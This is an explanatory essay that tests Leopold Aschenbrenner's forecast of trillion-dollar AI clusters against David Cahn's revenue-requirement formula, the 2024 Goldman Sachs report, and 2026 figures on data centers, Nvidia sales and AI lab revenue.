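# Paying for trillion-dollar AI clusters: Aschenbrenner's forecast and the skeptics

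## Aschenbrenner's case that AI revenue will pay for the clusters

Advanced AI models need very large numbers of specialized chips, buildings to house them, and power plants to run them. Companies have so far spent much more on this infrastructure each year than AI products bring in, because they expect revenue to catch up. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that revenue would grow fast enough for companies to build single computing clusters costing $100 billion and then, by about 2030, $1 trillion. The same month, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital and several contributors to a Goldman Sachs report asked whether revenue could ever repay even the spending already under way.

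Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Accountants charge it against profit over several years. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capex, so a company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. A run rate is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, it is well above the revenue of the past twelve months. Hyperscalers are the companies that run computing at the largest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. AI chips are used for training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for users and is what customers pay for. A training cluster is a group of linked chips that train one model together.

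Aschenbrenner made the forecast in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his online essay series Situational Awareness. He has since invested on the basis of that forecast through a hedge fund with the same name as the series. Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that the fund was based on the essay's thesis and had large positions in power companies and Bitcoin miners. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund grew to $45 billion, then nearly collapsed in July 2026 when memory-chip and data-center stocks fell and its lenders demanded more collateral. Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that it lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, and that it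 has stopped borrowing.

The fund's record is weak evidence about the forecast either way. AI shares can rise before AI revenue has repaid anybody, and a fund that borrows three or four dollars for each dollar of capital can fail while being right about the long run. But Aschenbrenner does now make money when other investors come round to his view. (Even the 2024 chapter ended with a hint that chip stocks were "still not even close to fully priced in".)

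### Two tables that measure different things

The chapter contains two projections. One compares the largest single training cluster in the world with the cluster that trained GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It gives cluster size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of that period.

| Year | Size against GPT-4's cluster | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
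|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1× | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 10× | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 100× | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 1,000× | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 10,000× | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

Aschenbrenner assumes growth of half an order of magnitude a year, which is about 3.2× a year, or tenfold every two years. He took that rate from the past growth of training compute and assumed it would continue.

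Aschenbrenner's cost column gives the cost of building the cluster, not the much lower cost of renting it for one training run. He points out that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and that a lab also needs the chips for experiments, failed runs and other models. Ten thousand H100s at about $25,000 each cost $250 million, and chips are roughly half the total, so the whole cluster costs about $500 million. At the same prices, a cluster 10,000 times larger would cost $5 trillion. He assumes that computing per dollar improves by about 35% a year, which from 2024 to 2030 would cut the cost by a factor of about six, to roughly $830 billion. He expects the need to build new power plants to push that figure back up. For the power column, he assumes 1 kW per H100-equivalent, including cooling and networking. A 100 GW cluster running all year would use about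 a fifth of current US electricity production.

His other projection covers everything the world invests in AI computing in a year, for training and inference, across all companies.

| Year | Total AI investment that year | Chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Power as share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% |
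| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% |

Aschenbrenner's best guess is that total AI spending will double every year. He started from Nvidia's data-center sales, which were then heading for $25 billion a quarter, and from the hyperscalers' rising capital spending. He checked this against a forecast by the chipmaker AMD of a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027, which would imply over $700 billion of total spending once buildings and power are included. In his forecast, total spending grows more slowly than the largest cluster because he expected a few leading labs to take a rising share of the chips.

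### From $1 billion to $100 billion

Aschenbrenner thought money was a looser constraint than power or chip supply. He argues that companies will invest if they expect the returns to justify it, and he bases that expectation on OpenAI's early sales. OpenAI's annual revenue run rate was reportedly $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024, a doubling in six months. If that pace held, the run rate would reach about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025.

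Aschenbrenner says the $500 million GPT-4 cluster had paid for itself through billions in annual revenue for OpenAI and its main backer, Microsoft. A 2024 cluster costing billions of dollars would pay for itself if the two companies reached $10 billion in annual revenue. Because clusters take years to plan and build, companies have to order the next one before the last has fully paid off, so investment runs ahead of revenue. They keep ordering as long as each tenfold increase pays off.

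The milestone Aschenbrenner cares most about is one big technology company, such as Google or Microsoft, reaching a $100 billion revenue run rate from AI. Such companies then had total revenue of $100 billion to $300 billion, so AI would have become a very large part of the business. "Very naively extrapolating", he arrives at mid-2026.

The arithmetic gives a later date than Aschenbrenner's. Going from $2 billion to $100 billion takes 5.6 doublings, or 34 months at six months each, and 34 months from February 2024 is December 2026. He gets an earlier date partly because he rounds the trend's $8 billion for February 2025 up to $10 billion and continues from there. Even from that higher figure, reaching $100 billion takes another 20 months, until the autumn of 2026. A delay of a few months would matter little on its own. The bigger weakness is that he takes the growth rate from two reports,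 six months apart, about one startup whose product had only just taken off, and applies it to established companies fifty times its size.

The repayment step is incomplete too, because it compares a year's revenue with the cost of one cluster, while revenue also has to pay for inference, salaries and the other clusters. Aschenbrenner estimates that the industry was investing $100 billion to $200 billion in 2024, and a $10 billion run rate is only 5 to 10 percent of that. Cahn's calculation starts from roughly the same industry-wide figure.

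Aschenbrenner uses Microsoft Office, which had about 350 million paid subscribers, to argue that $100 billion in AI revenue is plausible. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, about 117 million people would pay $1,200 a year each, or $140 billion in total. He says that for an average worker, $100 is worth only a few hours of saved time a month. The example is useful for illustrating scale, but the total depends heavily on both the share of subscribers who pay and the price. Halving both reduces it to $35 billion. The example also assumes that Microsoft could charge for a good part of the value its customers get, which depends on how many rivals sell something similar.

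Revenue that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year, while total investment in Aschenbrenner's table only doubles each year, so revenue can catch up. If both rates held, a single company's AI revenue would overtake the world's AI investment during 2029, at about $4 trillion a year. The chapter does not project that far, but his forecasts have since become bolder. In his November 2026 investor letter, Aschenbrenner predicted that the AI labs' annualized revenue would pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, in *少年AI股神丨對沖基金SA第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*. Under the 2024 rule of doubling every six months, OpenAI alone would reach about $400 billion by then.

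### Past $100 billion

Beyond that milestone, Aschenbrenner expects AI to become the main source of growth for America's largest companies and to raise their share prices. Each company would then be willing to invest many hundreds of billions of dollars, and the first corporate bond sale of several hundred billion would probably follow. For revenue past this point, he stops extrapolating and points to the wages of white-collar workers, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide. If those wages are $20 trillion, AI that captured 5% of them would earn $1 trillion a year.

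This works only if the models become good enough to substitute for workers. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that condition when he writes that "if we are truly on the path to AGI, the returns will be there". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the cognitive work people do. The wage figure won't persuade anyone who doubts that AGI is close, because the argument assumes most of what it is meant to prove. Aschenbrenner adds that if commercial returns fall short, a government could pay for the clusters for national security reasons.

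He also argues that economies have absorbed spending on this scale before. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each peaked at 0.4% of US GDP, about $100 billion a year today, whereas $1 trillion a year would be around 3%. Telecom companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars between 1996 and 2001. Private investment in British railways from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40% of a year's GDP, and the same share of US GDP today would be about $11 trillion over a decade. China has invested more than 40% of its GDP every year for two decades. In the Second World War, the US government borrowed over 60% of GDP, and the British and Japanese governments over 100%.

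These cases show that a country can find the money, but they are much weaker evidence that investors will get it back. Governments paid for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the wars without expecting a commercial return, and the Chinese figure covers a whole economy's investment, including housing and roads. Railways and telecoms are the close matches, since private investors paid for them in the hope of future revenue. Both booms ended in crashes in which many of those investors lost heavily, even though the tracks and cables stayed in use. The precedents also fit $1 trillion a year far better than the $8 trillion in the 2030 row, which is close to 30% of US GDP in 2024, though that comparison is a bit unfair because the table covers the whole world. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner treats sums like that as plausible only if AGI has already sped up economic growth.

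In another footnote, he raises what is probably his most important reservation. New general-purpose technologies have historically taken a long time to raise productivity because companies have to rebuild their work around them, and he thinks this could plausibly slow AI revenue in the years before AGI. He expects the delay to end abruptly once models can join a company much as a new colleague would. Revenue would then arrive late and jump, which would be a problem for anyone who had borrowed to build in the meantime.

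He also writes that AGI will "pretty likely" need a cluster of about $100 billion or less. The trillion-dollar cluster, the largest in his table, would be for superintelligence, or for AGI if it turns out to be harder than expected.

### The clusters of 2026

The cluster table's forecast of physical size, about 1 GW in 2026, has held up well so far. As of November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, which covers only the computing hardware. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, is second with 946 MW. Aschenbrenner's figure includes cooling, so both sites are somewhat above 1 GW on his measure. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated these figures from outside and expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of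 the true value.

The cost also fits Aschenbrenner's forecast. Epoch AI (2026) projects that Colossus 2 will cost $58 billion at full build, with 1,531 MW and the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3× a year, close to Aschenbrenner's 3.2×.

The match looks much worse for 2028. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW that year, less than a quarter of the 10 GW in the table. A lab could make up some of the difference with more efficient chips, or by spreading one training run over several sites, which Aschenbrenner named as a key uncertainty. Epoch AI also leaves out projects that have not broken ground. Still, a developer would have to build a site several times larger than Fairwater very quickly to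 meet the date.

These sites are also an imperfect test because the table describes clusters that train one model, and a data center isn't necessarily such a cluster. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings that share an owner or operator as one data center, whether or not a network connects them, and companies also use these sites for experiments and inference. So 1 GW is the most that a single training run at New Carlisle could use.

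Evidence from Anthropic suggests that actual training runs are far below that limit. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) on how its models have improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some record-setting ones, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, which Kaplan credits to rapid algorithmic progress. The usual outside estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25. A hundredfold increase by 2026, as in Aschenbrenner's table, would give 2 × 10^27, at least twenty times what most of these Claude models used.

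The gap is just as wide when measured in time. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a million H100-equivalents would perform 10^26 operations in about three days.

The figure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more compute, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted in the thread under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that recent gains came largely from better algorithms but that compute remains essential to AI research, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Elsewhere in the series, Aschenbrenner himself expected algorithms to contribute about as much as hardware. But Anthropic's figures do weaken the idea that each new generation of models requires a training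 run ten times larger. That could help or hurt the revenue argument. A lab that trains a strong model cheaply has less to earn back, but its rivals may be able to do the same, and then none of them can charge as much.

### A trillion dollars a year is not a trillion-dollar cluster

Total AI capex is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. This figure is comparable to Aschenbrenner's forecast for the whole industry, which he expected to spend over $1 trillion in 2027. He expected the largest single cluster that year to cost about $100 billion. He forecast a $1 trillion cluster around 2030, when the industry would be spending $8 trillion a year.

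Only a minority of the money goes to any one training cluster. Aschenbrenner expected inference to take a strong majority of the chips, and he noted that Meta had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters. Many companies also share the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and adding the labs inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the share under half. At the projected price of Colossus 2, $1 trillion would buy about seventeen sites like it. Microsoft's Wisconsin site would cost around $86 billion at the same price per megawatt, close to the $100 billion that Aschenbrenner thought might be enough for AGI.

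The largest clusters could still outgrow the industry for a while if the top labs take a bigger share of all chips, which Epoch AI thinks may happen within a few years. After that, the labs could expand only about as fast as total chip production, so a cluster could keep tripling every year only if the industry did too.

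## Cahn's calculation of the revenue AI spending requires

Aschenbrenner started from AI revenue and projected how much building it could support. Cahn works in the other direction. He starts from what companies spend on AI chips and calculates how much customers would eventually have to pay for AI products to make that spending worthwhile. He has published four results since September 2023, using essentially the same formula:

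1. Take Nvidia's data-center sales for a quarter and scale them up to a year.
2. Double the figure, because chips are about half the cost of a data center.
3. Double it again, so that the companies selling AI products keep a gross margin of 50%. (Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells.)

The result is the total that end customers must pay over the equipment's life to justify one year of AI capex. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) lists all four results. The table gives the sales and costs calculated backward from each one.

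| Version | Nvidia's annualized sales | Data-center cost | Required lifetime revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The four requirements add up to $3.1 trillion, and Cahn puts the total for everything built since ChatGPT came out at roughly $3 trillion. *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?* (Fernholz, 2026) presents the $1.5 trillion as AI infrastructure spending for 2026, but in Cahn's post it is the revenue required, and the spending is half that.

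The required revenue has kept rising since July. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026. Data centers supplied $107.6 billion, or about 93% according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four such quarters make $430 billion, which doubles to $861 billion for the data centers and doubles again to about $1.7 trillion in required revenue. Cahn's July version uses the forecast for the fourth quarter, which Nvidia puts at $130 billion, but that quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Without the extra week, and with the same 93% share, the forecast gives about $1.8 trillion.

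### What the two doublings stand for

Cahn has kept both factors of two but changed what they cover. In the first version, *AI's $200B Question*, he wrote that every dollar spent on a GPU (the type of AI chip Nvidia sells) requires roughly another dollar of energy to run it. Energy alone costs far less. If an H100 costs $25,000 and draws 1 kW, as Aschenbrenner assumes, five years of electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $2,600, a tenth of the chip's price.

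Cahn gave a better reason in the first update, Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* (2024), where the second dollar also pays for buildings and backup generators. He added that Nvidia had shown analysts the same 50% split in October 2023. Aschenbrenner also used this split. By 2026 Cahn described the factor as total data-center capex, including everything other than chips. Strictly, that excludes electricity, but on the figures above electricity would add only about 5%.

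The change to the margin matters more. In 2023 and 2024, the 50% margin belonged to the company using the GPU, such as a startup renting it from Amazon or Microsoft. Cahn warned in 2023 that the cloud company's own profit would come on top. In the 2026 version, a single 50% margin has to cover both the cloud company and the AI company, which makes the test more lenient than the earlier ones. If each kept 50%, the July 2026 figure would be $3 trillion for that one year's capex. The 50% is itself a round number. On the November figures, a combined margin of 30% would lower the requirement to $1.2 trillion, and 70% would raise it to $2.9 trillion.

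Nvidia's sales are also a less reliable starting point than they were in 2023, because Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, which Nvidia's revenue doesn't include. Cahn expects the formula to increasingly underestimate the required revenue, both because of these chips and because soaring memory prices raise the cost of a data center relative to its GPUs. As a check, he doubles the forecast for hyperscaler data-center capex in 2026, about $750 billion, and gets the same $1.5 trillion. The exact match looks partly lucky, since hyperscalers spend some of that money on chips from suppliers other than Nvidia, and 44% of Nvidia's latest data-center sales went to customers that it doesn't class as hyperscale.

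The formula also omits the cost of capital. It counts a dollar of revenue in five years as equal to a dollar spent today, though investors could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. If they want 10% a year and get their money back in five equal annual payments, the payments must add up to 1.32 times what they put in. That would raise the $1.7 trillion to about $2.3 trillion. Some of the return could come out of the 50% margin, but the margin also has to cover researchers, sales staff and taxes.

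### Lifetime revenue and yearly revenue

Cahn's best-known use of the formula is to estimate how far AI revenue falls short of the requirement. In 2023 he subtracted about $70 billion of AI revenue from the $200 billion requirement and found a shortfall of at least $125 billion. In 2024 the same method gave a shortfall of $500 billion. Nearly all the revenue he subtracted was hypothetical. He credited Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta with $10 billion each and six other companies with $5 billion each, and called these assumptions generous. The 2024 version cited reported revenue of $3.4 billion for OpenAI.

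Cahn subtracts one year's revenue from the revenue that the equipment must earn over its whole life. This mismatch doesn't matter if capex stays flat. If equipment lasts five years and earns the same amount each year, each year's purchases must earn a fifth of their lifetime requirement annually. After five years of building, five sets of equipment are running at once, and together they must earn the full headline figure each year.

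When capex is growing fast, the older sets are much smaller. If it doubles every year, last year's purchases were half the size of this year's, those of the year before a quarter, and so on. With R as the requirement for this year's capex, the revenue needed this year is:

R/5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) = 0.39 R

Nvidia's data-center sales rose 110% over the past year, which is close to doubling. So the November requirement of $1.7 trillion implies about $670 billion of revenue this year. Cahn's own series gives a similar figure of $3.1 trillion over five years, or about $630 billion a year.

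Both figures assume that a chip earns as much in its fifth year as in its first. If newer chips push its earnings down by 30% a year, more of the revenue has to come early, and the share needed this year rises from 39% to 55%. Construction delays lower that share, because a data center takes roughly two years to build (Cahn, 2025, *AI in 2026*) and some of this year's capex cannot earn anything yet.

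Growth in capex only postpones the need for the full headline revenue. If capex leveled off, large new sets of equipment would replace the small old ones, and the share of the headline figure needed each year would climb from 39% to 58%, 75%, 90% and then 100%. AI revenue would have to grow 2.6-fold over four years to justify spending that had stopped rising. Nvidia doesn't expect growth in spending to stop soon. It forecasts sales growth of about 75% in its next fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

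### Railroads and the GPU glut

Many readers answered the 2023 post by comparing GPUs to railroads, where the tracks were laid before the traffic came. Cahn agrees that the infrastructure will prove useful, but he objects that investors may still lose their money, and he thinks they are in a worse position than the railroad builders were.

A railroad that owns the line between San Francisco and Los Angeles faces little competition, so it can charge more. Computing is closer to a commodity that customers rent by the hour, and new suppliers kept entering the market. Businesses with high fixed costs and low running costs tend to cut prices until they barely cover the running costs, as airlines have often done.

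Tracks also stay useful for decades, while each new generation of chips lowers the value of the one before. Cahn's example was Nvidia's B100, then about to launch, which offered 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money. That halves the cost of computing, so the owner of an older H100 would have to halve its price to compete. Cahn thought buyers were overestimating what an H100 bought in 2024 would be worth three or four years later. He added that even the railroads burned through a lot of their investors' capital.

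Cahn has a stake in the argument too. He expects cheap computing to hurt the people who finance data centers and help the startups that rent them, and Sequoia invests in startups. (The 2023 post says as much, and both early posts end by inviting founders to get in touch.)

Cahn predicted a glut too early. In 2023 he expected one to follow the shortage, and in June 2024 he wrote that worries about getting GPUs had almost disappeared. He foresaw another shortage when the B100 arrived, but he called that a "final surge" in demand. Nvidia's quarterly data-center sales are now more than four times the $25 billion they were approaching at the time. By December 2025 Cahn was predicting that suppliers of chips, generators and cooling equipment would struggle to keep up with demand.

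Most of the evidence on prices also suggests scarcity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. The company's filing for its initial public offering describes this as costing "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In a glut, one would expect short-term capacity to be cheaper. Still, Anthropic is an unusually large customer in an unusual hurry, and may pay more than most. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, slightly higher than a year earlier, so it wasn't cutting prices much to find buyers, although it expects a margin of 71–72% next quarter. However, the newsletter that carried Fernholz's article in July also summarized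 a TechCrunch piece that described GPU prices as falling while supply broadened.

None of this settles the argument about aging chips. The H100s that Cahn had in mind will be three or four years old in 2027 and 2028, and old chips hold more of their value while a shortage lasts. His point about pricing power may apply to the AI models as well as the chips. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, but its revenue still grew by $5.4 billion.

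### AI revenue in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two largest sellers of AI models, and their revenue figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's own expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding its income from active subscriptions to a projection of what customers will spend on usage, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

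Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on October 31, up about 14% in a month. The company calculates it by multiplying usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. Revenue under standard accounting rules was $16.956 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion annualized. The run rate is higher mainly because it is based on a later month and the business is growing fast. Outside parties have not verified the run rate, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

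The companies also treat sales through cloud partners differently. According to the technology analyst Evans (2026), when a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price, while OpenAI leaves out the partner's share. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, found the same practice in Anthropic's filing. This difference explains a correction to OpenAI's reported revenue. News outlets had widely reported a run rate of $70 billion for OpenAI in September. Axios then reported in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the $70 billion counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. AI shares fell sharply on the news, Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. Counted the same way, the two labs' revenues are closer than $81 billion and $50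 billion.

Together the labs have a revenue run rate of about $131 billion, which is a fifth of the $670 billion needed this year on the assumptions above and 8% of the headline $1.7 trillion. In June 2024, OpenAI's $3.4 billion was 0.6% of the $600 billion that Cahn's formula then required. The labs' revenue now covers a much larger share of the requirement, although the gap in dollars has roughly tripled.

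Cahn's view has shifted since 2024, when he objected that nearly all AI revenue came from OpenAI. Two years later he wrote that Anthropic had gone from nothing to a rumored $60 billion and that "we should all stand in awe of that performance". He also conceded that AI coding offers a clearer path to repaying the capex than anything he could see when he began, though he did not say that this path leads to $1.5 trillion.

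The hyperscalers also earn AI revenue, but their published cloud figures combine it with revenue from ordinary computing. Amazon's cloud business took in $45.98 billion in the third quarter, up 39%, and Google's grew 103%. Meta and Google also use AI to improve their advertising, and report the gain as advertising revenue.

Adding cloud revenue to the labs' revenue would count many dollars twice. Suppose a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of it for computing. Together the two companies report $160 of revenue, but only the customer's $100 counts toward Cahn's requirement. The overlap is large. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30 under purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Some of the money comes from investors rather than customers. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, and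 Ehsan points out that part of their investment returns to them as cloud spending.

Those commitments also allow a version of Cahn's test for a single company. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. At a 50% gross margin, it would need average revenue of about $210 billion a year to cover that spending. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, likewise concluded that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

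### The $100 billion milestone

Aschenbrenner expected one big technology company to reach a $100 billion run rate from AI by about mid-2026. No company has clearly done so. Nvidia's sales are far higher, but they are the spending that AI revenue has to repay. Amazon's cloud business would qualify only if AI made up more than half of its $184 billion annualized revenue, part of which comes from Anthropic. That revenue grew by about $52 billion over the past year. Even if AI accounted for all of the growth, its run rate would already have had to be $48 billion a year earlier.

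OpenAI's revenue is the most direct test of Aschenbrenner's growth rate. Doubling every six months since February 2024 would have brought its run rate to about $90 billion by the end of November 2026. It reached a little over half of that, having doubled about every seven months on average. That is surprisingly close for an extrapolation from two data points, though the forecast is getting further off each month because revenue has recently plateaued.

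Anthropic, which Aschenbrenner did not base the forecast on, may reach a $100 billion run rate first. Its run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Evans, and has grown ninefold since. It was $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). It would pass $100 billion in late January 2027 at the average pace between July and October, or in mid-December 2026 at October's pace. The company warns in its filing that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

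## Goldman Sachs's 2024 report and its authors' later views

Cahn's formula gives the revenue that AI spending requires. Whether customers will ever pay that much depends on what AI is worth to them. The bank Goldman Sachs examined that question in *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), a report published on June 25, 2024. It presents the views of two skeptics and three optimists. The skeptics were Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research. The optimists, who expected the spending to pay off, were Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, and its analysts Kash Rangan (software) and Eric Sheridan (internet companies).

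Many readers still took the report as a verdict against AI. 404 Media headlined its article *Goldman Sachs: AI Is Overhyped, Wildly Expensive, and Unreliable*, and TheWrap pointed out that the bank had put its interview with Acemoglu at the top. But the editors saw room for AI shares to rise further, either because AI would start to deliver or "because bubbles take a long time to burst", and even Covello recommended that investors hold the chipmakers.

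Other contributors worried about supply. The bank's chip analysts expected several years of shortages, and Brian Janous, a former head of energy at Microsoft, predicted a painful power crunch. Carly Davenport, who covers utilities, expected data centers to use 8% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 3%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’* that they already use over 4% and that some government projections reach 12% by 2028.

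### Half a percent or nine percent

Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise US total factor productivity by about half a percent over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Acemoglu (2025) calculates the gain in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

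For the share of tasks, he started from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who found that AI could transform about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. That figure has no date attached, so he needed to know how many of those tasks would be worth automating within ten years. Neil Thompson and colleagues had estimated this for computer vision, at 23%, and Acemoglu applied their figure to all AI. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. For the savings, he averaged two studies and got 27% of labor costs. Labor is only part of what a task costs, and his result implies that it makes up about 53%:

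4.6% × 27% × 53% ≈ 0.66%

He lowered this to 0.53% because some tasks are harder for AI to learn than those in the studies. The gain in GDP is larger, about 0.9%, because automation also leads companies to invest more.

The 23% is the weakest number, because companies often have to fit a vision system to one particular job, while the cost of developing a language model can be spread over millions of users. If every exposed task were worth automating, the same formula would give about 2.8%. The choice of studies matters much less. Acemoglu left out one in which programmers saved 56% with an AI tool, because their task was unusually simple. Briggs calculates that including it would raise the average saving to 36%, which would bring the result to only about 0.9%.

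Briggs estimated a productivity gain of 9.2%, and he broke down the difference between the two forecasts himself.

| Assumption | Acemoglu | Briggs | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could do | 19.9% | 25% | +0.3 points |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% within ten years | All, eventually | +4.3 points |
| Savings and output per worker | 27% savings | Larger savings, and more output from workers who keep their jobs | +1.7 points |
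| New jobs and new tasks | Left out | Included | +2.4 points |

So half the gap comes from whether automation is worth paying for, and Briggs partly agrees with Acemoglu on this. He wrote that many tasks are not cost-effective to automate today and may not become so within ten years. They disagree more deeply about new jobs. Briggs cites research by David Autor and colleagues showing that 60% of workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Acemoglu replies that such effects are "not a law of nature" and depend on how people use the technology.

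The two forecasts are also closer than the gap between 0.53% and 9.2% implies. The report presents both as ten-year figures, but Briggs calculated the 9.2% for full adoption, with extra investment bringing the GDP gain to 15%. For 2034, he forecasts a GDP gain of 6.1%, about seven times Acemoglu's 0.9%.

Businesses won't knowingly pay more for AI than it saves them, so the two economists' figures put a rough limit on AI companies' revenue, though neither was forecasting it. US GDP is now about $33 trillion, so Acemoglu's 0.66% saving is worth roughly $220 billion a year. If the rest of the world saved at the same rate, the total would be around $800 billion. The growth-adjusted version of Cahn's test requires about $670 billion in revenue this year. Customers would have to pay AI companies most of their savings to cover that, and Acemoglu expected savings of that size only after ten years.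 Consumer subscriptions and advertising would add to this revenue. Briggs's 9.2% comes to $3 trillion in the US alone, though part of that is what displaced workers produce in new jobs, which doesn't bring AI companies any revenue.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu leaves out what may be the largest effect, AI speeding up research. He addressed this in the interview, but expected few if any such changes within ten years. That timeline now looks too slow. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), says that AI already appears to be speeding up research and development. Among its examples is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Faster research can take years to show up in GDP, though, so Acemoglu's figure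 for 2034 could still be about right.

When Briggs discussed jobs with Acemoglu and Thompson on a Goldman Sachs podcast in July 2026, he still expected AI to raise labor productivity by 15% at full adoption, according to Market Signal's *Goldman Sachs Exchanges* (2026). He also expected that AI would displace about 9% of US workers over ten years and that new jobs would absorb them.

### Covello's trillion-dollar question

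Covello objected mainly to the cost. He put the build-out at over $1 trillion within several years and asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" He argued that the internet was cheap from the start, and that Amazon could undercut Barnes & Noble because it had no bookshops to pay for. He saw AI as an expensive way to replace low-wage work. His team found that AI updated the historical data in its company models faster than people did, but at six times the cost.

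He didn't expect costs to fall much either. He argued that chips had become cheaper because rivals such as AMD forced Intel to cut prices, and that Nvidia had no comparable rival in AI chips. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, charged tens of millions of dollars per machine twenty years ago and now charges hundreds of millions for some.

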